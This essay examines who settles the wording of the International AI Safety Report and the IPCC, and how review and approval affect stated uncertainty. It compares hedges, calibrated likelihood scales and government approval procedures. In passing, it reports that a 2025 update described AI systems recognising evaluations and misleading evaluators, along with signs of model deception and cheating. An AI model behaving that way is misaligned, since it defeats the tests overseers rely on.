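# Who controls the wording of international AI science reports, and what happens to their stated uncertainty

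## The reports, the people who shape them, and what counts as a hedge

In international AI science reports, researchers assess the published evidence on artificial intelligence for governments. Much of that evidence is thin or disputed, so a large part of their work is stating how sure anyone can be. Governments commission the reports or nominate people to advise on them, and companies and civil society organisations read the drafts and suggest changes. This raises the question of who should settle the final wording, and how that choice affects the uncertainty readers see.

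### From Bletchley to the 2026 edition

The International AI Safety Report began at the AI Safety Summit that the United Kingdom hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Thirty nations agreed there to build a shared, evidence-based understanding of the risks of "frontier" AI, meaning the most capable systems, by way of an independent international report. According to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), the web page for the first full edition, the UK as host then commissioned Yoshua Bengio to deliver it. Bengio is a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and a winner of the Turing Award, the best-known prize in computing. Five publications have followed:

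- Interim report, May 2024. Bengio (2024), in *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, led 75 experts and confined the subject to general-purpose AI, that is, AI that can perform a wide variety of tasks. It came out in time for the AI Seoul Summit.
- First full report, 29 January 2025. Bengio (2025), in *International AI Safety Report*, had 96 contributors and wrote for the AI Action Summit in Paris the following month.
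- First Key Update, 15 October 2025, a date that comes from the Australian Department of Industry's *First key update* (2025). Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report*, covered new capabilities and what they imply for risk.
- Second Key Update, 25 November 2025, as dated in the Australian Department of Industry's *Second key update* (2025). Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report*, turned to safeguards and risk management.
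- Second full report, 3 February 2026. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) drew on more than 100 experts and wrote for the AI Impact Summit in India.

The Key Updates were not part of the original plan. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl argued in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (2025) that the field moves too fast for one annual report to keep up. No further edition or Key Update appears to have come out by early October 2026.

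By then a second body had started to publish. The United Nations set up its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025, with 40 members and a mandate to report every year, as L'Express noted in *Rapport de l'ONU sur l'IA*. Bengio co-chairs it with the journalist Maria Ressa. The panel released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, which Xinhua covered at the time in *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). In September it issued a report on AI agents and loss of control, which the Hindustan Times covered in *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained*.

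The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which predates both AI efforts, was founded in 1988 to assess climate research for its member governments. Mila named it as the inspiration for Bengio's report in *Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety* (2025). Scientists write the IPCC's reports, but governments agree on each sentence of the summaries with the authors present, a procedure called line-by-line approval.

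### Comment, consent and endorsement

The Chair is the scientist responsible for the International AI Safety Report, and Bengio has held the post from the start. The lead writers and the writing group, the experts who draft the text, work under him. For the 2026 edition, outside specialists read early drafts of the chapters. A consolidated draft then went to a wider group, whose members have quite different interests at stake.

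Countries and international organisations nominate the members of the Expert Advisory Panel, who need not be officials. The 2024 panel included a member of the US Department of Commerce, a Sony Group researcher and several university professors. The senior advisers are mostly academics. The external reviewers come from civil society and industry. The 18 companies that Bengio and colleagues list for 2026 include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, whose products the writers were assessing. The secretariat that organises the work had nine people from the UK AI Security Institute in 2026 and five from Mila, the Quebec AI institute that Bengio founded.

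A reader with a right to comment can suggest changes, which the writers can decline. A right of consent is much stronger, because its holder can block a text until they agree to it. Endorsement is public backing for a finished text. A government can endorse a report without having changed a word of it, and it can refuse to endorse one even after the writers have accepted all its comments.

Officially, the Expert Advisory Panel may only comment, and in the 2026 edition it "provided technical feedback only". The UK government went further about the 2025 edition, stating that "There was no industry or government influence over the content." This cannot be literally true, because according to the same page the writers considered all feedback, including industry's, and used it "where needed". The statement is defensible if it means that the writers did not need the consent of any company or government.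 Even this claim comes from the government that commissioned the work, and outsiders cannot check it against the review comments, most of which appear to be unpublished.

The three are easiest to confuse in claims of endorsement. In the press release *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report described the new edition as "backed by" the panel, whose nominees come from more than 30 countries and international organisations combined. The BetaKit article *Bengio-led AI safety report warns of growing risks amid rapid capability gains* omits the panel and describes the report as "backed by more than 30 countries and organizations". The press release thus presented technical feedback from individuals as backing, and the article presented it as the backing of states. The edition itself carries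 a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of any government that supported it.

### Six kinds of hedge

A hedge is wording that limits how strongly a writer makes a claim. One sentence of the interim report contains two hedges, a condition and a range. "If recent trends continue", Bengio wrote, by the end of 2026 developers will train some models with "40x to 100x more compute" (computing power) than the most compute-intensive models published in 2023. Without the condition, the sentence would be a forecast rather than an extrapolation, even with the same numbers.

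Probability words are the most familiar kind of hedge. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues wrote that "General-purpose AI will likely automate a wide range of cognitive tasks". The sentence gives no figure for "likely", so one reader may take it to mean 60% and another 90%. The IPCC tries to prevent this with calibrated language, a fixed vocabulary in which such words have published meanings.

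The next sentence in the same passage states a disagreement: "Economists disagree on the magnitude of future impacts". The writers then add that some economists expect new jobs to make up for lost ones, while others argue that employment and wages could fall significantly. This detail matters because a reader told only that "experts disagree" would not know what they disagree about or by how much. Under the principles behind the series, as summarised in the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024), a notice about the panel and its procedures, the writers should acknowledge where experts disagree and why.

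A remark on the quality of evidence works differently, because it leaves the finding unchanged but limits how far readers can generalise it. The October 2025 Key Update describes AI systems that recognised when they were being evaluated and misled their evaluators. Bengio and colleagues added that "this evidence comes primarily from laboratory settings", and that there is significant uncertainty about what it implies for systems in everyday use.

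Limits on scope are the easiest hedges to overlook. Bengio wrote in the interim report that the pace of AI progress depends on both technology and regulation, but that the report would cover only the technology. Readers who miss the second statement will mistake a partial answer for a complete one. Scope also changes between editions. The 2026 edition leaves out bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright, all of which the 2025 edition covered, to concentrate on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities. Bengio attributed this choice to "extensive consultation". The lack of a copyright section in 2026 is not evidence that the problem has shrunk.

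### Two ways for wording to go wrong

A claim becomes firmer when someone removes or narrows a hedge, and softer when someone adds or widens one. Either change can be an improvement, depending on the evidence.

Suppose that six trials, all in laboratories, have measured how much time AI assistants save on a routine programming task, and that the savings run from 10% to 40%. A sentence that fits this evidence would be:

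> In laboratory trials, AI assistants cut the time for a routine programming task by 10% to 40%.

A firm with 1,000 hours of such work a month can expect to save 100 to 400 hours if the laboratory results hold in its offices.

Now a company that sells the assistants reviews the draft and asks for a crisper line. The writers oblige:

> AI assistants cut the time for a routine programming task by 40%.

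The range and the remark about laboratories, both warranted hedges, are gone. The firm now plans on 400 hours, four times what the weakest trial supports.

Or suppose instead that the objection comes from a labour ministry that dislikes talk of automation, and the writers print this:

> AI assistants may cut the time for a routine programming task by 0% to 40%, though experts disagree.

No trial found a saving of zero, and in the example no expert has disputed the trials. The extra hedges are there to satisfy the ministry, and they are also false, because they express a doubt that nobody who knows the evidence has. This second failure is harder to catch because people seldom complain about a sentence that looks cautious.

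Adding an unwarranted hedge carries risks, just as removing a warranted one does. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that do not work, and those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed. A lost hedge pushes a government towards acting too early, while a spurious one pushes it towards waiting too long.

### Pressure or new evidence?

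If the next edition of the invented report gave the saving as 5% to 40%, the reason might be that a seventh trial, this time in working offices, found 5%, or that the ministry complained again. The printed sentence would be the same either way. The main difficulty in judging the real reports is that comparing two editions shows that the wording changed, but not why.

Readers can sometimes trace a report's firmer tone to a dated event. Work on the first full report ended on 5 December 2024. Before publication, OpenAI released early test results for its o3 model, which did markedly better than earlier models on hard programming and reasoning tests. Bengio added a signed note saying that the pace of advances "may remain high or even accelerate", with the hedge that there was no public information about o3's real-world capabilities. If the results had arrived two months earlier, the writers would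 presumably have worked them into the chapters, and anyone comparing editions would have found firmer sentences with much less explanation.

The forecast about compute is a less clear case. The interim report gave a range of 40x to 100x, and in January 2025 Bengio wrote "roughly 100x". The new wording kept the condition about recent trends but dropped the range, so the claim became firmer by the definition above. Yet the summaries of both editions put the growth of training compute at about 4x a year. At that rate compute grows 64-fold in three years and about 100-fold in three years and four months, so either version fits the stated trend. The writers may have had better estimates, chosen a different starting date, or wanted a shorter sentence, or a reviewer may have asked for the change. The two summaries don't show which explanation is right, and they contain no evidence of pressure.

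Some wording changes have no scientific finding behind them. Up to the October 2025 Key Update, the disclaimer read that the report "does not represent" the views of the governments that supported it. From November 2025 it reads "does not necessarily represent". The new wording is softer, and the change may come from legal drafting habit.

Bengio attributes the firmer tone of the 2026 edition to new evidence. "There were a number of concerns that were only theoretical until this year," he told the news site Transformer for its article *Yoshua Bengio* (2026). His examples included signs of deception and cheating by AI models. If he is right, readers should want firmer wording on those subjects. As Chair, he is describing his own work, but anyone can check part of his account by looking up whether the studies behind a changed sentence are newer than the previous edition. Publication dates can't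 establish whether a reviewer's comment changed how the writers described those studies. Checking that requires the comment, the drafts from before and after it, and the writers' reply. The IPCC has left a far fuller record of this kind than the AI reports have, which is why the climate case matters to a question about AI.

There are four views on who should settle the wording. Some people would give an independent chair the last word. Others would have governments approve the text, as they do at the IPCC. A third group would have appointed scientists agree among themselves, which is broadly how the UN panel works. A fourth group doubts that every disagreement needs settling and would print the dissent in the report.

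## View one: an independent chair should have the last word

The International AI Safety Report already gives its Chair the last word. Yoshua Bengio hears objections from governments, companies and fellow scientists, then settles the wording himself. This should appeal to anyone who cares about stated uncertainty, because a reviewer can get a sentence softened only by showing that the evidence is weak. How well this works depends partly on the written rules and partly on what they leave out, such as who appoints the Chair.

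### The rules of February 2024

Paragraph 17 of the rules in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety*, published on 1 February 2024, gives the Chair, not the governments, "final decision-making authority" over the scope of the report, the membership of the writing group and the content, "including wording in the final version". In a press release the same day, *International expertise to drive International AI Safety Report*, UK officials named the IPCC among the models for the rules, but the rules differ from the IPCC's on who has the last word.

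The Chair's power over wording is the obvious one, but he sets the scope and picks the writers earlier. He decides which uncertainties readers hear about at all when he sets the scope, and influences how the first draft describes them when he picks the writers. He also appoints the senior advisers, who give the writers "direction, advice, and support".

Governments come in through their nominees on the Expert Advisory Panel. Between a draft and the printed text, the procedure goes like this:

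1. The panel meets at least twice while the report is in progress. The Chair runs the meetings, and members comment on drafts.
2. The Secretariat collates the panel's comments and coordinates the edits that follow from them.
3. The Chair and the Secretariat try to bring the members to a consensus on the content (paragraph 31).
4. If the meetings do not produce one, the Chair decides the substance of the dispute (paragraph 32).
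5. The panel receives a near-final version. Members who still disagree may have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix (paragraph 33).

Only panel members have the option in the last step, so a company or senior adviser who loses an argument is not entitled to a footnote.

Two paragraphs deal directly with uncertainty. Under paragraph 8, the writers should "clearly state where expert consensus exists" and explain disagreements. Under paragraph 10, they should "acknowledge the limitations of evidence cited, where relevant", which matters more here than in an older field because paragraph 9 allows them to cite work that has not been peer reviewed. These duties are sensible but loose. The rules don't define probability words, and no one has the job of checking a draft against paragraphs 8 and 10, unless one counts the Secretariat's general duty to deliver a report "to a high quality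 and on time".

The word "consensus" also causes a problem because it has two meanings. In paragraph 8 it means agreement in the field, which the writers should describe correctly, while in paragraph 31 it means agreement among some thirty nominees about a text. Suppose nearly all specialists accept a finding and three panel members do not. The quickest way for the panel to reach consensus is to write that "experts disagree", which would misstate the consensus in the field. Paragraph 32 guards against this by letting the Chair stop negotiating and decide, but he has to be willing to use it, and the same rules require him to try for agreement first.

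### Rules with an expiry date

Paragraph 15 limits everything after it, including the Chair's final say, to "the first two iterations of the first report", which were the interim report of May 2024 and the full edition of January 2025. Paragraph 14 calls for the rules to be reviewed and updated before any further report.

The UK government stated that the writers had developed the January 2025 edition in line with the principles and procedures, which the Chair and the panel had agreed. It is less clear which rules applied to the 2026 edition, because no revised version of the principles and procedures appears to be public. In October 2025, the change log on the UK government's notice about the rules listed only the original publication and a new list of panel members from July 2025. The government has also moved the report to a separate website, so an update may exist elsewhere. The Chair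 and the panel may also have agreed an update without publishing it, or carried on as before.

Read strictly, the paragraph that gave Bengio the last word lapsed in January 2025, and the 2026 edition does not quite restore it. In the disclaimer, Bengio and colleagues repeat paragraph 16 almost word for word, so that the Chair has "ultimate responsibility" for the report. But they also write that the independent writing team "jointly had full discretion" over its content under his leadership. Because that discretion is joint, the disclaimer does not settle who should prevail if Bengio and his lead writers disagreed about a hedge.

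Stephen Clare, one of the two lead writers, was more definite a week after publication. He spoke on *Inside The Second International AI Safety Report* (2026), an episode of The AI Policy Podcast from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. He said the team made decisions about content independently, and that they were made "ultimately by Yoshua Bengio". The practice therefore seems to have continued after the paragraph was gone.

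### How the 2026 edition took shape

More than 30 people wrote the 2026 edition. Carina Prunkl and Clare led the group, with three chapter leads and four core writers ranking above the other writers. Prunkl and Clare took over from Sören Mindermann, the scientific lead of the two earlier reports, and Daniel Privitera, their lead writer. Mindermann and Privitera advised the Chair while he planned the new edition, from February to July 2025, and then stayed on as consultants.

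According to Clare, the writers first chose subject experts to review individual sections. Bengio and colleagues thank about 70 informal reviewers by name, including the labour economist David Autor. The consolidated draft then went to the panel, the senior advisers, the companies and about 30 civil society organisations. The writers, chapter leads, lead writers and Chair considered the comments and adopted them "where appropriate".

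The order probably affects what each group can change. When a specialist objects to an early draft, the writers can still rebuild the argument. Governments and companies see a chapter whose structure is already set, so the easy changes are small ones, such as replacing "will" with "may" or adding a clause about disagreement. In 2024 the panel was involved earlier. Bengio thanked its members for "initially shaping the report's scope" and later commenting on the full draft. Their advice on scope may well have changed the report more than any comment on a sentence.

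Much depends on the phrase "where appropriate", which has no published test. Stephen Casper, who led the section on technical safeguards, gave the writers' account when he appeared with Clare on The AI Policy Podcast. He said the designers of the process had deliberately made sure that the writers "were not obligated to incorporate feedback from industry or from government", but that the writers did have to take up feedback from some of the "formal report chairs and members and advisors". By "members" he may have meant colleagues on the writing team, which would be ordinary editing. But if he meant members of the panel, then people nominated by governments had more than a right to comment, however their role was officially described. He was speaking off the cuff, so his remark is weak evidence either way.

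### Nothing to trade

In his forewords to both the interim report and the 2025 edition, Bengio wrote that the UK government had agreed to a condition that was important to him: "the scientists writing this report should have complete independence". He did not explain how independence protects statements of uncertainty, but the argument is easy to reconstruct.

The hypothetical labour ministry wanted writers to report a saving of 0% to 40% when the trials had found 10% to 40%. If the ministry had a right of consent, it could offer its approval in return for the wider range. The writers would then have to choose between including a false hedge and having no report, and many honest people would include the hedge. Under the 2024 rules, no reviewer can make this trade, because the report will be published whether or not they approve. The writers only have to check whether any trial found a saving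 of zero.

The argument also applies to firmer wording, since a company that wants the range cut to a flat 40% is in the same position as the ministry. Casper offered one real case, in which a "very prominent AI organization" disliked a paragraph in the first chapter and failed to get it changed. He named neither the organisation nor the paragraph. The case shows that the writers refused a powerful reviewer at least once, but not how often they gave way or whether they were right to do so.

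An independent chair can also change a report faster, which affects its stated uncertainty. Bengio's late note on OpenAI's o3 model in the 2025 edition discusses another model released in January 2025, so he finished the note at most four weeks before the report appeared on 29 January. He admitted that o3 had done well on an abstract reasoning test that he and many other experts had thought "out of reach until recently". He also asked readers to bear in mind that AI had gained capabilities since the contributors wrote their risk assessments. Thirty governments could hardly have agreed on such a text, sentence by sentence, in the same time. However, a last-minute addition gives reviewers little or no chance to object, and the note doesn't indicate whether the panel saw it first.

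The claim that nobody has anything to trade needs some qualification. According to the UK government's July 2025 list, panel members will also "share and promote the findings" in their own countries. A Chair who wants that help has a reason to keep nominees happy, even though he does not need their consent. Governments can also stay away. The United States had a panel member on the July 2025 list but is not among the countries that Bengio and colleagues name for 2026. Bengio was less insistent on distance at the start. In the UK government's press release on the day the rules came out, he said that the Bletchley countries "will all have a hand in its writing", although the rules gave them the much smaller role of commenting on it.

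### A Chair with public views

A rule that frees the Chair from outside pressure does not guard against his own leanings, and Bengio's are well known. Goldman (2026) wrote in *Fortune* that he had been one of the AI industry's "most alarmed voices" because of his warnings that superintelligent systems could threaten humanity's existence. She also reported that his recent research had changed his outlook "by a big margin". He still worries about governance, warning in a July interview with GZERO Media (2026) that the technology was evolving faster than the institutions responsible for overseeing it.

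Bengio also has an institutional interest as Scientific Director of LawZero, a non-profit that researches safer ways of building AI. A finding that existing safeguards fall short also implies that the world needs work like LawZero's. When the 2026 edition came out, he said in a press release from the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report that the gap between technological progress and effective safeguards "remains a critical challenge". He may be right, but he has the final say over how the report describes this gap and has built part of his career on closing it.

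The rules do little to address this. Under paragraph 7, the reports should be transparent about "the interests of those contributing", and the 2026 edition discloses LawZero as one of Bengio's affiliations. But there is no procedure for a Chair to stand aside from a chapter in which he has a stake, or for the panel or the senior advisers to overrule him.

Bengio has responded by separating his roles. He was speaking as a researcher, not as Chair, when he told Transformer that an international agreement on AI was in countries' "rational interest". This is good practice in an interview, but it cannot show that he keeps the roles apart when he chooses between "may" and "is likely to" in the report.

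The people Bengio appointed are better evidence. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, has been a senior adviser on all three main reports, and his colleague Sayash Kapoor joined the writing group for the 2025 and 2026 editions. The two are known for arguing that AI will change society gradually, as earlier technologies did, a view far from Bengio's own. A Chair who wanted only agreement would have chosen other people. The text also reflects this range of opinion. The interim report's highlights include, in a single sentence, both the view of some experts that a slowdown of progress "is by far most likely" and the opposite view.

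On at least one point, the interim report was also more restrained than its Chair's own summary of it, which he published on his personal website in May 2024. Bengio (2024), in *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, listed as one of the report's main takeaways that people should use their collective power over AI's course "as soon as possible". The matching highlight in the report is that the decisions of societies and governments will determine the future of AI, with no mention of haste. A blog post is less formal than an official report, and this comparison rests on a single sentence, but one would expect this kind of difference if colleagues and reviewers were restraining him.

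The 2026 report's scope also suggests that Bengio did not use it to advance his private concerns. He told Transformer that the use of AI to build monopolies, or to entrench politicians in power, gets less attention than it deserves. The two earlier reports each had a section on market concentration, but the 2026 edition, over which he had the final say, has none. Still, dropping a subject is an exercise of the Chair's power too, and readers who share his worry now have less information about it.

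On this evidence, the charge that Bengio bends the wording towards his own views looks weak, but the arrangement would do little to stop him or a successor from doing so. Somebody with access to the comments could test the charge fairly simply by counting how often the writers accepted requests for softer and for firmer wording on a topic such as loss of control, then checking both sets against the cited studies. The 2024 rules call for a process that is "open and publicly known", but they do not require anyone to publish comments, drafts or replies.

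### A secretariat inside a government

The UK AI Security Institute, which supplies most of the Secretariat, is part of the British government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Clare described its staff on The AI Policy Podcast as "just responsible for delivery of the report", and the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report (2026) wrote of "operational support". Under the written rules, the Secretariat had a much broader role. It was to collate the comments and coordinate the edits, but also to advise the Chair on whom to appoint as writers, work with him towards consensus on the panel, and advise him "on making the report suitable for a policy audience".

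None of these tasks gives control over the wording, but each gives some influence. Whoever condenses thirty sets of comments into one list can make an objection look central or minor. Advice about a policy audience puts hedges at particular risk. A sentence with a range, a condition and a remark about laboratory evidence is hard for a minister to read, and an editor who wants it to read well will be tempted to cut those first.

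The UK also has other roles in the process. In the interim report's acknowledgements, the Secretariat thanked the institute that hosted it for comments and feedback, so the same body both organised the review and took part in it. The institute also tests AI systems, which gives it an interest in how the writers describe such tests. The department's chief scientific adviser, Chris Johnson, sat on the panel for the 2025 edition. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, published by the think tank IAPS, called the report "UK-led" and judged its scope narrow and its set of stakeholders limited, though it also credited the report with accomplishing a great deal in a short time.

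Perhaps the most serious gap in the rules is that they contain no procedure for choosing, reappointing or removing a Chair. The UK government, which had commissioned Bengio, announced that he would continue "as chair for 2025". A Chair can have complete freedom over one edition and still depend on a government for appointment to the next. There is no sign that this has influenced Bengio, who hardly needs the job, but a less eminent successor might feel more pressure.

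The defenders have two good replies. The first is that the advice about a policy audience, whatever it was, does not seem to have hidden the uncertainty. In the 2025 edition Bengio wrote that the contributors had restructured the report to make it more relevant to policymakers, "including by highlighting evidence gaps". For 2026 he added more specific scenarios and forecasts to help policymakers understand the range of possible outcomes. If he describes these changes correctly, writing for officials made some hedges easier to find. But these are changes of structure and emphasis, and a report that lists its evidence gaps prominently can still omit the uncertainty range from an individual sentence.

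The other reply is Clare's point that he, Casper and the rest of the team work under contract to Mila, not to the British government. This puts some distance between the writers and the government, but it brings them closer to the Chair, who still advises Mila. A writer who wants to keep a hedge that Bengio would cut is arguing with the founder of the organisation that holds the contract. Most of the writing group have posts at other universities and institutes, so they probably depend little on Mila. Clare, whom the 2026 edition lists as "Independent", may depend on it more, and he and Prunkl were the two people best placed to argue with the Chair about the whole text.

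In January 2025 the UK government committed to providing the Secretariat until "a suitable long-term international home is agreed". Thirteen months later, after another edition of the report, the Secretariat was still in the UK's AI Security Institute.

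## View two: governments should approve the wording

Under the second view, a sentence enters the official summary only once governments have agreed to it. The labour ministry in the earlier example would then have a right of consent, which it lacks under the AI report's rules. Supporters accept the risk because a government that has agreed to a sentence will find it hard to dismiss the science later. Their model is the IPCC, whose documents attach several conditions to this right.

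### How a sentence gets through the IPCC

Governments come in before anyone writes a word. They agree the scope and outline of each report and nominate many of the experts from whom the IPCC's officers choose the authors. Even an outline can cause a fight. According to *Governmental Approval*, a scholarly chapter on the procedure, terms such as "fossil fuel" have met opposition because oil-producing countries wanted to divert attention from the main drivers of climate change. The authors then draft on their own, and their text goes through the stages that the IPCC (2013) laid down in *Procedures for the Preparation, Review, Acceptance, Adoption, Approval and Publication of IPCC Reports*:

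1. Experts review the first draft, normally for eight weeks.
2. Governments and experts review the second draft for at least eight weeks, together with a first draft of the Summary for Policymakers. Each government sends one combined set of comments.
3. The authors prepare a final draft, and governments comment in writing on the summary once more.
4. Government delegates meet and go through the summary line by line, in consultation with the authors, until they agree. They accept the chapters as a whole, without negotiating the sentences.

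Each chapter also has two to four review editors, who check that the authors have properly considered every substantive comment and that real controversies appear in the text. They can't be authors or reviewers of the same chapter, and they report in writing to the governments. The published rules of the International AI Safety Report don't include this role.

The two efforts differ most in what they publish. *How does the IPCC review process work?* (IPCC, 2024) reports 206,478 comments on the Sixth Assessment Report. The IPCC publishes the drafts, the comments and the authors' replies with each finished report, so a reader can look up a request for a softer word and see why the authors granted or refused it. The record is probably thinner where governments have most power. In the same document, the IPCC promises a written reply to every comment on the first two drafts, but not to the 13,889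 comments in the final government round or to what delegates say in the meeting.

### What the authors can refuse

The authors' presence at the meeting is supposed to keep the summary accurate. *How does the IPCC approve reports?* (IPCC, 2024) states that their presence ensures any changes are "scientifically robust" and consistent with the chapters. The formal procedures state only that the scientists in charge of the chapters "should be consulted", but descriptions of the practice give authors more power. Live Science's *How are IPCC reports written?* states that authors can veto any text they consider inaccurate, and Climate Service Center Germany's *IPCC made easy* (2023) states that they decide whether a government's amendment is scientifically correct. The veto therefore appears to rest more on firm custom than on written rules.

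The authors can refuse the labour ministry's false range of 0% to 40% because it is inaccurate, but the ministry can then propose deleting the sentence, and the authors can't call a deletion inaccurate. They can argue that the summary would be unbalanced without the sentence, but that argument is harder to win at the end of a long meeting.

Governments cannot approve a summary that contradicts the chapters, but if the approved wording differs from a chapter, the authors may edit the chapter to match. They must list these changes in writing, so readers can at least find them.

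### Words with published meanings

The IPCC tells its authors to use calibrated language. Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, set out two scales, and the IPCC was still using two when *Uncertainty* (2022), a chapter in a scholarly book, described its practice. The first scale is for likelihood:

| Term | Probability of the outcome |
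|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Because the ranges overlap, an outcome with a probability of 95% is both "very likely" and "likely", so a government can ask for the weaker word without asking for a false statement. Authors who want to refuse have to rely on another part of the guidance, the instruction to choose the wording that "conveys the most information to the reader".

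The second scale is for confidence, which authors base on two ratings. They rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, considering its type, amount, quality and consistency, and the agreement as low, medium or high. They then choose one of five levels of confidence, from "very low" to "very high". There is no formula for choosing the level, though more evidence and more agreement should go with more confidence. Where both are poor, authors report the two ratings without a confidence level.

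Confidence levels are not probabilities, so "high confidence" does not mean 80%. Authors who give a likelihood without a confidence level indicate that their confidence is high or very high. In every case, the chapter must include a "traceable account" of how the authors weighed the evidence. Mastrandrea and colleagues also warned that groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it, and suggested that each author write down an estimate before the discussion starts.

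*Confident, likely, or both?*, a study of three IPCC special reports, describes continuing debates about how to interpret the scales. Mastrandrea and colleagues themselves noted that readers may interpret the same likelihood word differently when the consequences seem more serious.

### An AI claim in the IPCC's vocabulary

In the 2026 edition of the AI report, Bengio and colleagues wrote that between now and 2030 "it is plausible that progress could slow or plateau", continue at current rates or accelerate dramatically. Neither of the IPCC's scales includes the word "plausible".

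To replace it, the writers would first have to say what they are measuring. One possible measure, already in the report, is the length of programming task that AI agents can reliably complete, which rose from under 10 minutes to about half an hour in a year. On that measure, "current rates" might mean two- to fourfold growth a year. Anything lower would count as a slowdown and anything higher as dramatic acceleration, because the original wording has no category for mild acceleration.

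Now imagine two writing groups with these estimates:

| Outcome by 2030 | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Progress slows or plateaus | 10% (very unlikely) | 35% (about as likely as not) |
| Progress continues at current rates | 80% (likely) | 35% (about as likely as not) |
| Progress accelerates dramatically | 10% (very unlikely) | 30% (unlikely) |

Either group could endorse the sentence that Bengio and colleagues published. A finance ministry planning for 2030 would act quite differently on the two sets of numbers, but it can't tell from the word "plausible" which set the experts believe, or whether they have any numbers in mind.

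Group B has a further problem, because the guidance forbids using "about as likely as not" to express a lack of knowledge. If its 35% only means that nobody knows, it should drop the probabilities and write something like this:

> AI progress to 2030 could slow, continue at current rates or accelerate dramatically (limited evidence, low agreement).

This is probably the closest match to what the 2026 writers meant, since they call the future pace "hard to predict". It hardly differs from their sentence, but the words in brackets commit them to saying that the evidence is thin and that experts disagree about it. A writer who thinks the data on past trends are fairly good would object to "limited" and propose "medium evidence, low agreement". Readers would then know that the dispute is more about how to interpret the data than about a shortage of it.

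The third outcome in the 2026 sentence is also conditional: progress may accelerate dramatically if AI systems begin to speed up AI research. Under the IPCC guidance, the writers would assess the cause and the effect separately. If they put the chance of such a speed-up at 30%, and the chance that it would then lead to dramatic acceleration at 50%, the chance of both is 15%, which is "unlikely". They should still mention this possibility, because the guidance encourages authors to report improbable outcomes with large consequences.

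### Why let governments in?

The best argument for government approval is that it makes findings harder to dismiss after publication. A government that dislikes a finding can say the science is too uncertain to act on, but this is harder if its own delegation agreed, in front of the scientists and other governments, that the outcome was "very likely". Climate Service Center Germany says that governments "explicitly acknowledge" the IPCC's statements by approving them. In slides on the IPCC's history and process, the University of Southern Denmark (2022) describes the result as "global ownership" of a text that its authors must always be able to vouch for.

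Governments do not approve the wording of the AI report. Members of its Expert Advisory Panel give only technical feedback, so a minister can truthfully say that the government never agreed to any of it. Approval would not legally bind a minister, and a new government could still repudiate what its predecessor accepted, but it would have to do so openly.

The other argument is that calibrated language makes it hard to change a hedge without anyone noticing. If a draft summary says "very likely" and the approved one says "likely", the lowest probability the wording allows has fallen from 90% to 66%. Anyone with both versions can see the change and check whether the evidence in the chapter supports it. If an editor of the AI report changed "will likely" to "may well", nobody could say whether the claim had become softer, or by how much.

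This is a good argument for calibrated language but a weaker one for government approval, because Bengio could use the IPCC's scales in his next report without giving governments a vote. Approval does add one safeguard, since a ministry that wants a weaker word has to ask for it in front of delegates who may want a stronger one. In the AI report, the ministry's nominee sends comments that the Secretariat collates, and other governments may never learn of the request.

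### Who has proposed an "IPCC for AI"?

In August 2024 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, published *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, the paper that called the scope of Bengio's report narrow. It had 24 authors and grew out of a July workshop held by Carnegie and the Oxford Martin School. The paper recommended that the UN produce a broad report every few years, written jointly by scientists and officials, much as at the IPCC. It described the negotiation itself as valuable because the officials who take part go on to make policy at home and in other international bodies.

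They did not want governments to approve the wording of every report. They also called for a separate annual report on the risks of advanced AI, with independent academics in editorial control and governments doing little more than endorsing the questions. One reason was speed, and another was that governments can dilute findings, especially when a report assigns "likelihoods to future scenarios". So even these supporters of approval would not have let governments approve the passages where stated uncertainty matters most. *How the global community can come together to understand AI’s risks*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, later called the plan "the beginnings of a solution".

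The paper also considered two milder versions of government involvement. States approve the summaries of IPBES, the intergovernmental body on biodiversity, but usually in less detail than at the IPCC. They review drafts from UNSCEAR, the UN's committee on radiation, without approving them. The paper argued that the UNSCEAR model would suit AI less well because it depends on a fairly stable science and a committee of only 31 countries. It also acknowledged that a full IPCC model might be too ambitious, given how politicised the IPCC has become.

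Robert Trager, one of the 24, returned to the subject with two colleagues while states were negotiating the UN panel. Their *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) proposed a council of 40 member states that would approve an annual report by independent experts. The experts' text would stand unless two-thirds of the council, or 27 states, voted to change a passage. Any state could add a footnote of dissent. If the council failed to reach consensus on the whole report, the same majority could approve it.

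Under the proposal, a sentence would stay in unless two-thirds of the council voted to remove it, whereas at the IPCC a sentence needs governments' agreement to be included. But Morse and colleagues gave the experts no veto over the council's amendments, so twenty-seven states could insert a false hedge and the experts could only protest. It would make sense to combine the two-thirds rule with the IPCC custom that scientists can refuse inaccurate text.

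In August 2025, UN member states agreed on a panel of appointed scientists whose reports need no government approval. Costa Rica and Spain led the negotiations, which Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* (2025) called "arduous".

### The objections: speed and vetoes

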